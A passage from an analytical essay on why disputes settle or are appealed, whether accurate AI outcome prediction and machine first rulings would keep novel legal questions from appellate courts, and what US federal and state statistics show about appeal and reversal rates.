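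To illustrate the last explanation, suppose that plaintiffs deserve to win 30 of 100 trials, and that the trial court wrongly decides one in ten of the cases that each side deserves to win. It rules against 34 defendants, 7 of them wrongly, and against 66 plaintiffs, 3 of them wrongly. If every loser appealed and the higher court corrected every mistake, defendants would win 21% of their appeals and plaintiffs 5%, even though the trial court had no bias.

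Eisenberg and Farber modelled the relationship between win rates at trial, appeal rates and success on appeal, and estimated the model on matched records from the American federal courts. The results favoured the weak-case explanation and were evidence against a pro-plaintiff bias in the trial courts. Eisenberg and Farber defined a deserved win as one that an appellate court would let stand. That definition is sensible for measuring error, but it means less where the appellate court is making the rule.

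If cheap first rulings attracted weaker claims, the contrast would grow. If plaintiffs deserved to win only 10 of 100 cases and the error rate stayed at 10 percent, only 1 of the 82 plaintiffs who lost would have lost by mistake. Judges who saw many weak appeals might read them quickly and miss the occasional one that raised a new legal question.

### Whether bad rules attract challenges

In 1977 Paul Rubin proposed that litigation improves the law even if judges do not try to, and George Priest extended the idea in the same year. Both were concerned with economic efficiency. Suppose that sparks from trains burn crops beside a railway. The railway could prevent the fires for $3 million, while the farmers could avoid the damage only by leaving land empty, which would cost them $5 million. An efficient rule makes the railway pay for the damage, because the railway can prevent it for less.

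Rubin considered parties who expect the same dispute to recur and cannot bargain away the future losses. Suppose the law leaves farmers to bear a loss caused by a railway, and overturning it would gain the farmers $5 million and cost the railway $3 million. Even a 10% chance of that $2 million joint gain is worth $200,000, so the two sides will litigate if their combined legal costs are lower than that. Once the rule has changed, restoring the old one would cost the farmers more than the railway would gain, so they settle. Parties therefore keep litigating bad rules until a judge replaces them, and leave good rules unchallenged.

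Priest's version works even if no one cares about the future. Inefficient rules cause larger losses, which raise the stakes and make settlement less likely. Suppose that courts hear 10 disputes a year under an inefficient rule but only 5 under an efficient one, and that each case has the same small chance of switching the rule. The law would then be efficient two thirds of the time, even though judges chose without regard to efficiency.

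Landes and Posner accepted part of this but thought it overstated the tendency towards efficient law. Rubin had assumed that a successful challenge replaces a bad rule while a failed one changes nothing. The two argued instead that most rulings shift the balance of precedents only slightly, and can do so in either direction. A court that is likely to apply a bad rule will usually strengthen it, so the extra litigation in Priest's model could entrench the rule. In Landes and Posner's own model, when both sides had equal future stakes, litigation occurred mainly where the law was already efficient. Bad rules went unchallenged but still guided behaviour. They suspected this result came from assuming that the parties always agree on the odds. They also noted that precedents become less useful for predicting outcomes as they age, which should eventually revive disputes.

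Landes and Posner's more lasting objection is that precedent is partly a public good, because it benefits people who did not pay for it. If neither party expects a similar dispute, neither gains from clarifying the law, and Rubin's mechanism stops working. Associations, class actions, test cases and outside briefs can bring future stakes into a lawsuit, but someone has to organise and pay for them. They also saw this as a reason to pay judges from taxes and keep litigants' fees low. A government that subsidised machine rulings but charged the full cost of human appeals would do the opposite, since the appeals produce most of the precedents.

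Barzel (2000), in *Dispute and Its Resolution*, is more hopeful, at least about contract law. Unclear law leads to more lawsuits, but if many pairs of people have the same dispute, one sufficiently clear ruling can settle it for all of them. Very few appeals can therefore suffice, provided one of those people has enough money at stake to appeal first.

In Priest's model, cheap first rulings help only if bad rules raise the stakes enough to justify an appeal. A rule that increases a typical loss from $1,000 to $2,000 will not prompt an appeal that costs $3,000. The effect also depends on whether the machine learns from its own past rulings. If it does, a doubtful reading could become more entrenched with every unchallenged case, much as Landes and Posner feared. If it learns only from human precedents, its rulings would add no formal weight to a bad rule, but they would not help remove it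 either.

Rubin later became less optimistic. In *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, he and Depoorter review decades of later work and conclude that it undermines some of the early confidence. One study they cite is a 2009 model by Thomas Miceli, in which the law can fail to improve if the share of judges biased against efficient rules exceeds the share of litigated cases that involve inefficient rules. If inefficient rules account for 60% of litigated cases, for instance, selection can still improve the law when half the judges are biased, but not when 70% are.

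### Repeat players and the choice of cases

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, started with the parties instead of the rules. He contrasted "one-shotters" such as injured drivers, who rarely go to court, with repeat players such as insurance companies, which go often, have little at stake in any one case and have the resources to plan ahead. An insurance company knows the procedure, employs specialists and can absorb occasional losses. It can also "play for rules" by settling where it expects a bad precedent and appealing where it expects a good one. An injured driver will usually give up the chance of making good law for more money now. Over time, Galanter argued, the precedents should come to favour repeat players, even if the judges are impartial.

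One example comes from Stewart Macaulay's study of disputes between American car manufacturers and their dealers. A dealer could have everything at stake in a lawsuit over a cancelled franchise, but few cases threatened the manufacturer with a serious loss. The manufacturers could keep fighting until they got interpretations of the law that would guide their staff.

Galanter also cited figures showing that the US government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. This is strong evidence that the government was selective. It is less clear that selectivity helped it win, since it won about 70% of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than the roughly two thirds that appellants won in general. Galanter presented the essay as speculation and acknowledged that only a small fraction of lawsuits involve any disagreement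 about the rules. A quarter-century later, *A Classic at 25* argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing is important to litigation.

One-shotters may also have repeat players on their side. Depoorter and Rubin describe work by Rubin and Martin Bailey on American injury lawyers, who gain from every expansion of liability and share information through their professional association. These lawyers can supply the interest in precedent that each client lacks. A new legal idea can also spread after a settlement, because lawyers hear about unusually generous settlements and cite them in later negotiations. Both effects depend on claimants having lawyers, and a tenant who submits her complaint through a website and accepts the machine's answer has nobody to tell her that she could challenge the repainting clause.

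Outsiders sometimes pay for a settlement to avoid a precedent. In Piscataway Board of Education v. Taxman, a white teacher challenged her dismissal under an affirmative action policy. After the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, civil rights groups helped fund a settlement with her. *Precedent Lost* uses the case as an example and concludes that courts should not treat a settlement differently just because a third party funded it.

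*The Problem of Biased Precedents* (Avraham and Rosen-Zvi, 2025) proposes letting outsiders pay to keep a case going until a court rules. With "judgment insurance", an interest group, charity or public body that wanted a ruling would guarantee the plaintiff the judgment she could expect to receive, and charge her no premium. "Settlement insurance" would guarantee her the amount the other side had offered to settle. If a landlord offered a tenant $3,000 to withdraw her appeal, an insurer could promise her that amount whatever the court decided, so she could afford to continue. The insurer would have to find her before she accepted the landlord's offer, and it might have very little time if machines decided such claims in minutes and the landlord paid as soon as a tenant objected.

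## Whether accurate outcome prediction removes novel cases from court

Companies now sell forecasts of how a lawsuit will end, and there are two opposing views on whether better forecasts would keep novel disputes out of court. On one view, forecasts improve only where the law is already clear, so parties to routine disputes settle and a larger share of the cases left in court raise open legal questions. On the other view, parties settle novel disputes too, because both sides consult the same forecast and their estimates converge even when the outcome is uncertain.

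### Uncertainty without disagreement

Suppose 100 disputes, 90 routine and 10 novel, are each worth $90,000 and have the same costs as the cyclist's claim. Under the Priest–Klein trial condition, the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning is more than 33 percentage points above the defendant's estimate of it. In 30 of the routine disputes and 5 of the novel ones, the plaintiff puts her chance at 80% and the defendant puts it at 40%. These 35 disputes go to trial, and one in seven of them concerns a novel question.

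Suppose the parties get a forecasting system that is accurate on settled law and useless elsewhere. In 25 of the 30 routine disputes, the defendant accepts the system's forecast that the plaintiff has a 75% chance of winning. The gap between the two sides' estimates falls to 5 points, and they settle. Ten trials remain, and five of them are novel, the same number as before. Appellate judges would have fewer routine cases to read but would see no more new questions.

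Now suppose that everyone uses the same system and believes its predictions, and that it gives the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning in each of the five novel disputes. The gap between the two sides' estimates is then zero. The plaintiff will accept anything above $30,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000, so they only have to agree on an amount in that range. All five disputes settle, although nobody has learned anything about how a court would rule.

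If both parties fully accept a shared forecast, a single error replaces their independent errors εp and εd, so Pp equals Pd however large σ is. Klerman and Lee note that the trial rate falls to zero as the parties' own predictions become perfect. A shared forecast could have the same effect even if it were inaccurate.

The parties also do not have to trust the forecast completely. If each moves only a quarter of the way from its own estimate towards 50%, the plaintiff's 80% becomes 72.5% and the defendant's 40% becomes 42.5%. That 30-point gap is already too small for a trial. However, a plaintiff may have good reason not to move at all. A forecast of 50% can mean that the system has no basis for a prediction, and her lawyer may have found an argument that no earlier case contains. A party that wants a precedent may also refuse to settle, whatever its odds of winning.

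### How well current systems predict

Many early reports of high accuracy came from an easier task than forecasting. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) draws on a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually did so. Many of the others gave the model the text of the judgment, including the verdict. The few real forecasts were much less accurate.

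Deleting the verdict doesn't fully solve this, because the judge also decides what the facts were. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that these findings usually aren't final until the judgment is, so no litigant could enter them into a system beforehand. If the driver and the cyclist disagree about the driver's speed, an input that says "the driver was doing 45" already contains most of the answer.

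*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from such hints. The researchers trained models on short summaries of UK employment tribunal decisions and tested them on 1,128 claims. The best model scored 62.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives wins, losses and other outcomes equal weight. Doctoral students specialising in employment law scored about 51 using the same summaries. A model that could use only 200 three-word phrases, such as "claimant failed to", scored 56. When the researchers removed those phrases before training, the best model's score fell only to 61.6.

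Watson and colleagues conclude that models can find useful signals even without the phrases that give away the outcome. But the list of those phrases was probably incomplete, since two legal reviewers who checked a sample of 30 agreed only 73% of the time on which ones gave the outcome away. The remaining text was also written by a judge who had already decided the case, so the models might do considerably worse with a claim form.

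Since Kapoor and colleagues wrote, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) have avoided the problem in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* by using only what a lawyer could have read while the case was open. They collected the filings in 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 American states, trained a model on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. At each filing, the model forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Its forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting settlement. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% were right 95 to 97% of the time, but the model made them at only about one filing in twenty.

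Accuracy is higher at the US Supreme Court. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on fifteen years of the Court's filings, oral arguments and decisions, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 82% of the 54 cases correctly. The leading crowd of human forecasters predicted 76%, about three fewer cases, but did better than the model on individual justices' votes. The model also had the transcript of the oral argument. By that stage the parties have paid for nearly all of the litigation, so they save much less by settling than they would have earlier.

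General-purpose chatbots have had more mixed results. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every argued case of the following term. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but much of the success with individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological line-up rather than analysis of the case. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

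### Whether novel cases are harder to predict

None of these studies reports accuracy separately for novel and routine cases. The nearest substitute is the uncertainty measure used by Lera and colleagues. Uncertainty is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one outcome and high when it spreads the probability across all three. They compared a basic model, which had facts such as the court, the type of claim and the type of party, with a full model that also had the text of the filings, the outcomes of similar cases and the records of the judges and law firms. The extra information raised accuracy by up to nine percentage points in cases of low or moderate uncertainty but made no difference in the most uncertain cases.

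This fits the view that prediction mainly helps with routine disputes. The most useful information was how often plaintiffs had won the most similar earlier cases, and a dispute on an unsettled point may have no close match. But a case can also be uncertain because the outcome depends on a witness nobody has questioned yet. Lera and colleagues say they cannot separate unsettled law from missing information in their data. They also found that the hardest cases were hard from the first filing and lasted longer, and that forecasts did not generally become more certain as the record grew.

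Their settlement figures don't fit well with the idea that clear cases settle. Only about a quarter of the most predictable filings came from cases that eventually settled. The share rose to more than half at low to moderate uncertainty, then fell to about a third among the least predictable filings. The measure itself produces part of this pattern, because a nearly certain forecast usually predicts a win or a loss. The researchers also had to count a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff if the court record showed only a dismissal. Still, it is plausible, as they suggest, that many clear cases end in a default judgment or an early dismissal because one side never really contests them. Better prediction would therefore remove fewer routine cases than the trial condition suggests.

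Prediction can also remove routine grounds for appeal. Kapoor and colleagues, who are sceptical of general forecasting, describe a simple model that the US Social Security Administration uses to spot mistakes likely to get a decision sent back. It might flag a ruling that refuses benefits without mentioning one of the claimant's medical conditions. That check needs only the benefits claim and the decision. Fixing such mistakes early would reduce appeals for error correction, but an open question about the meaning of the benefit rules would remain.

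The Supreme Court results are evidence against this. Most cases the Court hears involve a disputed question of law, so a system that worked only on settled law should do badly on them. Stiglitz's model did best on decisions issued in June, predicting 90% of them, although these are often the most controversial of the term. The justices tended to divide along familiar ideological lines. The model did worst on criminal procedure, where it got 6 of 10 right. The answer to a new legal question can therefore be predictable if the forecaster knows the judges well enough, and parties can settle such a dispute as easily as a routine one.

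This probably applies to fewer disputes in ordinary courts. Stillwell and Harrington found that the chatbots predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow and often technical grounds. Whether a forgotten $20 transfer restarts a time limit is a technical question with no obvious ideological side. The lower-court judge who decides it may also have little record on similar questions.

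Stiglitz also used the forecasts to test Priest and Klein's theory with estimates of the probability of winning made before the decision. Earlier researchers had to infer this probability from win rates. The predicted chances of reversal averaged 65% and clustered somewhat above 50%, and very few cases had almost no chance of reversal. The Court tends to choose cases it wants to reverse, which would explain why the chances were above even. So uncertain cases do reach the Court today, when few opponents share a forecast they both trust.

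### When both sides see the same forecast

The strongest evidence that forecasts lead to settlement comes from Mexico's largest labour court. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff gave the parties in live cases a personalised prediction of the outcome. Settlement rates nearly doubled and the average case became shorter. According to the 2018 working paper, the effect appeared only when the worker was there to receive the prediction, which suggests that lawyers did not always pass it on. According to a summary on the development economics site VoxDev, the parties were overconfident on average, and workers with private lawyers were particularly misinformed.

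These predictions were statistical, so they could correct people who were wrong about how such cases usually end. A plaintiff who learns that workers like her recover far less than she has claimed has a clear reason to lower her demand. It is less certain that she would lower it in response to a 50% forecast on a question no court had answered. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (Niblett 2025) described a project on how algorithmic predictions affect settlements in civil disputes. Stiglitz cites the resulting experiment, by Benjamin Chen and Niblett, as showing that forecasts bring the two sides' beliefs closer together.

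Both sides may end up with the same information even if only one buys a prediction. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models a dispute between a driver and a cyclist. If the driver buys a prediction and it favours him, he shows it to the cyclist. If he says nothing, she infers that it favours her. Either way, they both learn the likely result and avoid a trial. If they had agreed on the odds from the start, they would have settled without paying for a prediction.

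The argument depends on the cyclist knowing that the driver bought the forecast, and on the forecast being perfect. Gans acknowledges that an imperfect forecast would not give the two sides identical beliefs, though he expects the main results to hold. The assumption of a perfect forecast is weakest for novel disputes. If the driver's forecast is 50%, the cyclist can infer very little from his silence.

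People can also draw different conclusions from the same information. *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997) describes earlier experiments in which negotiators with more self-serving views of a dispute were less likely to reach an agreement, and in which this bias caused the deadlock. A plaintiff who is sure her case is special can treat a 50% forecast as an average for weaker claims than hers.

Forecasts may not be shared. Lera and colleagues warn that repeat players are best placed to use them, and that the forecasts may be most accurate for the routine claims that companies bring against people without lawyers. A private forecast would also help a finance company identify early the few borrowers whose debts it should forgive to avoid a bad precedent.

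### The claim that prediction completes the law

Benjamin Alarie, a legal scholar who co-founded the tax-prediction company Blue J, is more optimistic about where this leads. In a 2016 article, he predicted a "legal singularity", in which more data and better methods of inference would remove almost all legal uncertainty. People might still dispute the facts, but once these were known, their legal consequences would be clear and the law would be functionally complete. Alarie and Abdi Aidid expanded the idea into a book in 2023. Anthony Casey and Niblett, another founder of Blue J, argued in 2017 that prediction could replace general rules with specific instructions for each person's situation.

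If they are right, a shortage of novel appeals would be harmless, because few questions would need an answer. Prediction would also have benefits well before that point. People who know what the law requires are more likely to comply with it, and those with a dispute can resolve it sooner and for less money.

But parties can use a forecast to settle without answering the legal question. Suppose a system gives every borrower with a forgotten transfer a 50% chance of winning, and each of them settles a $3,000 debt for $1,500. After a thousand settlements, the forecast is still 50% because no court has ruled. In practice, these borrowers owe half the debt. No judge would have chosen that rule, because a debt is either enforceable or too old to enforce.

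A confident forecast raises a different problem because it relies on past decisions. Stiglitz cites Brown v. Board of Education, in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in state schools in 1954. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority of the justices were ready to overturn the precedent allowing segregation. A model trained on the Court's earlier decisions would probably have predicted defeat. Because Marshall's side went ahead anyway, Stiglitz expects heavy reliance on prediction to slow legal change rather than stop it. The greater loss may be in minor cases, unnoticed outside the field, where judges gradually adapt a rule by distinguishing one set of facts from another.

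Other critics worry about the reasoning that would be lost. David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach feared in 2021 that prediction would gradually make the legal system less able to adapt. Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Stiglitz quotes, observes that legal prediction draws on legal arguments but adds none. Judges could also come to rely on prediction. Chief Justice John Roberts has said that ruling against an algorithm's confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage".

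Stiglitz suggests that the process might partly correct itself. Fewer rulings would leave forecasters with older and sparser data, their forecasts would get worse, and parties who misjudged their chances would start bringing cases again. That could happen if the two sides made different mistakes. If both kept trusting the same outdated forecast, they would still agree on the likely outcome and settle.

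Courts have some control over how early parties can predict outcomes, because they decide when to release the information that forecasters use. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., began naming the judges for each appeal earlier, partly in the hope that some parties would settle to avoid a particular panel. A court that wanted more cases to reach a decision could announce the names later. The timing would make little difference if a machine gave the first ruling and people could test their case on it before filing. Both sides would then know the first ruling in advance and could disagree only about whether a human judge would change it.

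## How often rulings are appealed and reversed in US courts

Nobody knows exactly how often people appeal in American civil cases, because court clerks count the appeals that parties file but not the rulings that parties could have appealed and chose to accept. Researchers would need to know the current rate before they could tell whether machine rulings or better forecasts were reducing appeals.

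### The denominator problem

When a judge dismisses a case because the parties have settled, there is normally nothing to appeal. But a party can sometimes appeal a ruling made in the middle of a case. Federal records show how each case ended, but not whether anyone could have appealed.

Krafka, Cecil and Lombard (1995), in *Stalking the Increase in the Rate of Federal Civil Appeals*, tried to get around this for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. They matched a sample of nearly 125,000 civil cases that ended between 1977 and 1987 to any appeals, then calculated the appeal rate with two denominators. The larger included every case that ended after a judge had taken some recorded action, which overstates the number of appealable cases because some of them settled. The smaller included only cases decided on the merits, whether on a motion, by a jury or after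 a trial before a judge, so it leaves out other rulings the loser can appeal, such as a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction. The true rate should lie between the two results.

The appeal rate can vary severalfold depending on which cases are in the denominator. Suppose 1,000 cases end in a year, judges acted in 600 of them and decided 300 on the merits, and the parties file 90 appeals. The appeal rate is 9% if the denominator is all cases, 15% if it is cases in which a judge acted, and 30% if it is cases decided on the merits.

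To track trends, Krafka and colleagues used the simplest ratio, appeals to all civil cases that ended. This ratio stayed at around 10 appeals per 100 cases, but it is sensitive to the mix of cases. In 1985, Social Security and benefit-repayment cases made up nearly 32% of the civil cases that ended in the federal trial courts, but only 5% of the appeals. In most of the repayment cases, the government was suing to recover defaulted student loans or overpaid veterans' benefits. The borrowers rarely contested these claims, and many cases ended in default judgments. If the overall rate that year was 10 per 100, these two groups had fewer than 2 appeals per 100 cases, while all other cases had 14. A large enough increase in student-loan claims could therefore lower the national appeal rate even if no litigant behaved differently.

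A change in the mix of cases can also make people look more eager to appeal. In 1990, an official committee on the federal courts warned of a "crisis of volume" in the appellate courts and blamed it mainly on a greater readiness to appeal. Civil appeals nearly tripled between 1977 and 1993, while the number of civil cases ending in the trial courts only doubled. But Krafka and colleagues traced most of the extra growth to prisoners' cases and civil rights claims. Appeals by prisoners rose from 14 to about 25 per 100 cases, and the rate in other civil rights cases rose almost as much. Without those groups and the Social Security and repayment cases, the rate held steady at about 8.6 per 100 throughout.

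### State civil trials

Starting with trials avoids much of the problem, since nearly every trial ends in a ruling that someone can appeal. Farole and Cohen did this for state courts. The parties appealed 15% of the 26,950 trials in the study, and appellate judges reversed or modified the result in 840. That is 35% of the appeals they decided on the merits, but 3% of the trials. About half of the 840 were full reversals, or fewer than one trial in sixty.

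As the basic economic model predicts, people appealed more often when more money was at stake:

| Award at trial | Trials | Share appealed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,780 | 14% |
| Under $100,000 | 11,380 | 10% |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 3,530 | 26% |
| $1 million or more | 700 | 44% |

Trials with awards of at least $1 million made up under 3% of all trials but about 8% of the appeals. Among the trials they reviewed, appellate judges reversed or modified the result in 49% of those with awards of $100,000 or more and 26% of those in which nobody won any money. Losers filed most of the appeals, but 4% of winning plaintiffs also appealed, for example because they thought the award was too small.

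These estimates are based on 1,290 appeals from courts in 156 counties. The margin of error is about two percentage points for the overall appeal rate, but about ten points for the largest awards. The true reversal rate could be between 27% and 42%. Even so, the difference between large and small awards is far too big to be due to sampling error.

The 15% applies only to trials, because Farole and Cohen left out cases that ended in other ways. Federal figures suggest that people appeal less often in those cases. Krafka and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a 24% appeal rate after full federal trials in 1977 and early 1978. In 1977, the rate for all federal civil cases that ended after some court action was 15.6%. Krafka and colleagues suggest that trials lead to more appeals because more is usually at stake. The woman with the store card would probably never get a trial, so none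 of these rates describes a borrower like her.

### Federal reversal rates

The regional federal courts of appeals hear nearly all federal appeals apart from patent cases and a few other specialised types. They closed 40,411 cases in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. Of these, 14,442 were closed on procedural grounds. Court staff, not judges, handled 11,082 of the procedural closures, so more than a quarter of all closed cases ended without a decision by a judge.

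After setting aside cases that the courts had merged with others, U.S. Courts counted 24,318 decisions on the merits and a reversal rate of 7.9%. The rate excludes 2,608 petitions that began in the appellate courts. The remaining 21,710 decisions divide as follows:

| Type of appeal | Decided on the merits | Reversed | Reversal rate | Argued orally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 6,962 | 521 | 7.5% | 20% |
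| Prisoners' petitions | 4,681 | 208 | 4.4% | 10% |
| Other civil | 6,965 | 802 | 11.5% | 43% |
| Bankruptcy | 648 | 28 | 4.3% | 75% |
| Administrative agencies | 2,454 | 152 | 6.2% | 18% |

The rates are low partly because of how U.S. Courts classifies the results. If appellate judges uphold a finding that a driver caused an accident but throw out the damages, the federal table lists the case as affirmed, even though the ruling may save the driver a lot of money. The Georgia Court of Appeals' *Caseload Statistics* lists such mixed rulings as reversals. The federal table also has a separate column for the 246 appeals that judges only sent back for more work, so those don't count as reversals either.

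The reversal rate for prisoners is low for a different reason, which is that refusals of permission to appeal count as decisions on the merits. A prisoner who has failed to overturn a conviction or sentence through a habeas petition, which challenges the legality of detention, generally needs this permission, called a certificate of appealability, to appeal. There were 2,226 refusals, nearly half of the decisions on the merits in prisoners' appeals. Without them, the reversal rate would be 8.5%.

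Differences like these explain much of the gap between the 35% that Farole and Cohen found and the 11.5% for federal civil appeals. The state figure would be about 17% if it included only full reversals, and the federal figure would be 13% if it left out appeals that the judges dismissed. The state figure also covers only appeals from trials, while the federal one includes appeals from cases that ended on a motion. State and federal judges may really differ, but these numbers aren't enough to establish that.

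A single batch of cases can also distort a national rate. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, decided 417 bankruptcy appeals on the merits during the year and reversed only one. It had received just 55 new bankruptcy cases, so most of the 417 probably belonged to one large group of related appeals. Excluding the Second Circuit raises the national reversal rate in bankruptcy from 4.3% to nearly 12%.

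The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., is recorded as reversing 153 of 176 criminal cases, or 86.9%, while no other circuit exceeded 17%. U.S. Courts doesn't explain the figure, but presidential clemency is very probably the cause. PBS's *DOJ moves to erase seditious conspiracy convictions of Oath Keepers, Proud Boys* recounts that on 20 January 2025, President Trump granted clemency to all of the more than 1,500 people charged over the attack on the US Capitol. Many of them had appeals pending in Washington.

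The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Glenn Allen Brooks* (2025) shows what could then happen to such an appeal. In a one-page order of 24 March, three judges vacated the judgment against Brooks and told the trial court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. They didn't say the trial judge had made a mistake. The federal table has no column for vacated judgments, so clerks probably entered orders like this one as reversals.

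The timing also fits. The court's criminal decisions on the merits rose from 53 in the year to June 2024 to 191 in the following year, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* caseload profile, then fell to 30 in the year to June 2026, according to its *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. Without the Washington cases, the national reversal rate for criminal appeals in the year to September 2025 would have been 5.4% instead of 7.5%. More than a quarter of the criminal reversals recorded nationally that year may therefore have had almost nothing to do with correcting errors.

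### Filing totals and trends

The regional courts of appeals received 41,824 cases in the year to September 2025, 5% more than in the previous year, according to U.S. Courts. The circuit totals for the year to June 2026 add up to 44,203, about 8% more than in the year to June 2025. These totals include old cases that the courts reopened. There were 2,585 of them in the year to September 2025, half of which were agency appeals in the western states of the Ninth Circuit.

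The recent growth follows a long decline. U.S. Courts recorded 68,473 filings in 2005, so the 2025 total was 39% lower. The decline was very uneven:

| Type of appeal | 2005 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative agencies | 13,713 | 5,611 | −59% |
| Prisoners' petitions | 17,034 | 8,430 | −51% |
| Criminal | 16,060 | 9,392 | −42% |
| Other civil | 15,780 | 14,382 | −9% |

U.S. Courts has changed its counting method since 2005, which may account for some of the smaller differences but can't plausibly explain the drops of more than 40%. Ordinary civil appeals, the closest federal equivalent to the disputes over the store card and the deposit, have declined far less than the total has.

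People without lawyers filed 20,878 cases in 2025, half of all new cases, and that number grew by 9%, according to U.S. Courts. A lack of legal help evidently doesn't stop everyone from appealing. But many of these people are prisoners, who can often have the filing fee waived and may have years of their lives at stake, so their appeals are weak evidence of whether a borrower with a $3,000 debt would appeal.

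In the same year, there were 22,812 civil appeals and 303,563 new civil cases in the federal trial courts, or 7.5 appeals for every 100 new cases. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of about 10 per 100, because Krafka and colleagues divided by cases that had ended. In March 2026, the federal trial courts received about 108 civil cases per million people, up from 75 a year earlier, according to TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026*. Habeas petitions from detained immigrants were the fastest-growing category. If most of those petitions end without an appeal, they will lower the civil appeal rate even if people are no less willing to appeal, much as the student-loan cases did in the 1980s.

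State courts hear many more appeals than federal courts do, but the national figures are older and less complete. The latest multi-state count, *2022 Caseload Highlights* (Moffett, Gibson and Robinson, 2024), covers the 36 states with usable figures for every year from 2018 to 2022. Appellate courts in those states received 135,095 cases in 2022. Filings had risen after the pandemic but were still below their 2018 and 2019 levels. Civil appeals were down 8% from 2018 and criminal appeals were down 25%, though not all 36 states reported the two types separately. Plea agreements help explain why criminal cases produce relatively few appeals.

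The state courts decided 55% of their appeals on the merits in 2022. They refused permission to appeal in another 11%, and the remaining 34% ended before a decision. Of the appeals they decided, they affirmed 73% and reversed 20%, and the rest had other outcomes. The reversal rate is lower than Farole and Cohen's 35%, but it also covers criminal appeals, agency appeals, and civil cases that never went to trial.

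State appeals were already declining before the pandemic. The Court Statistics Project's *Appellate Caseloads, 2016* put the average decline at 1% a year. Some states have seen much steeper drops. In Missouri, civil appeals to the state's intermediate court fell by a third, from 2,217 in 2012 to 1,491 in 2024, according to Missouri Courts.

Meanwhile, the trial courts' caseload is growing in areas that rarely produce appeals. Contract disputes, small claims and debt collection account for much of the increase in preliminary reports from about 20 states and territories, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. Most of these claims are for modest sums, and many borrowers never respond. The number of cases like the store-card dispute could therefore rise for years without many more of them reaching appellate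 judges.

### Why the figures don't measure novelty

Court statistics sort appeals by subject and result, neither of which shows whether a case raised a new legal question. For example, a reversal because the trial judge added up the damages wrongly lowers the affirmance rate but makes no law. Affirming a ruling that a borrower's forgotten $20 transfer doesn't restart the time limit for suing over the debt raises the rate, and may also settle the question for every borrower in the state.

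A high appeal rate also doesn't show that appeals raise new legal questions. Krafka and colleagues suspected that many prisoners' appeals came too late or raised points that established precedent already covered. They inferred this partly from the high appeal rate, so their suspicion is weak evidence. But in 1993, judges decided nearly 89% of prisoners' appeals without oral argument, compared with 63% of civil appeals overall. In 2025, they decided 90% of prisoners' appeals and 57% of other civil appeals without argument.

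Oral argument is a rough sign that judges thought a case needed attention, although whether a case is argued also depends on local practice. Publication as a precedent is a more direct sign, but the federal tables of appeals and reversals don't record it. A precedential opinion can also apply a settled rule to slightly different facts, so a full count of precedents would probably overstate the number of novel disputes.

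The appeal rate would be especially misleading if machines began to give first rulings. Suppose a state's judges make 1,000 rulings a year, the losers appeal 100 of them, and 5 of those appeals raise a new question. A machine then begins to decide claims over 9,000 small debts a year that creditors used to write off, and 50 of the losers appeal, none on a new question. The appeal rate drops from 10% to 1.5%, but the appellate judges still see 5 new questions a year.

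The opposite could happen just as easily. If the machine took over the original 1,000 disputes, the 5 people with a new question might accept its answer while 5 others with routine complaints decided to appeal. The rate would still be 10%, but the judges would have no new questions to answer. Nobody would notice this from the statistics, so a researcher would have to read the appeals and then check a sample of the unchallenged rulings.

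## Which cases are appealed, and how many make new law

Researchers can follow individual cases from trial to appeal to see which losers appeal and which of them succeed. In American state courts, plaintiffs and defendants appeal their losses in civil trials about equally often, but defendants' appeals succeed about twice as often. Counting the appeals that settle a new legal question is much harder.

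### Why defendants win more of their appeals

In *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (2009), Eisenberg and Heise followed 8,038 state trials in 46 large counties and 549 concluded appeals. Appellate judges reversed the trial court in 41.5% of defendants' appeals and 21.5% of plaintiffs'. They also reversed jury verdicts more often than decisions by a judge sitting alone (33.7% compared with 27.5%). In *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?* (2015), Eisenberg and Heise repeated the study on 8,872 later trials and found almost the same gap between defendants and plaintiffs.

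Heise and Wells (2016), in *Revisiting Eisenberg and Plaintiff Success*, merged the two sets of trials. They left out nearly a fifth of the appeals because the appellant had won at trial and presumably wanted more. In the rest, they counted an appeal as successful if the judges did anything short of fully affirming the trial court. Defendants did better than plaintiffs in all twelve types of case, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Seven of the types show how much the figures vary:

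| Type of case | Trials appealed | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial | Defendants' appeals that succeeded | Plaintiffs' appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | 26% | 52% | 52% | 29% |
| Product liability | 22% | 42% | 44% | 29% |
| Fraud | 20% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
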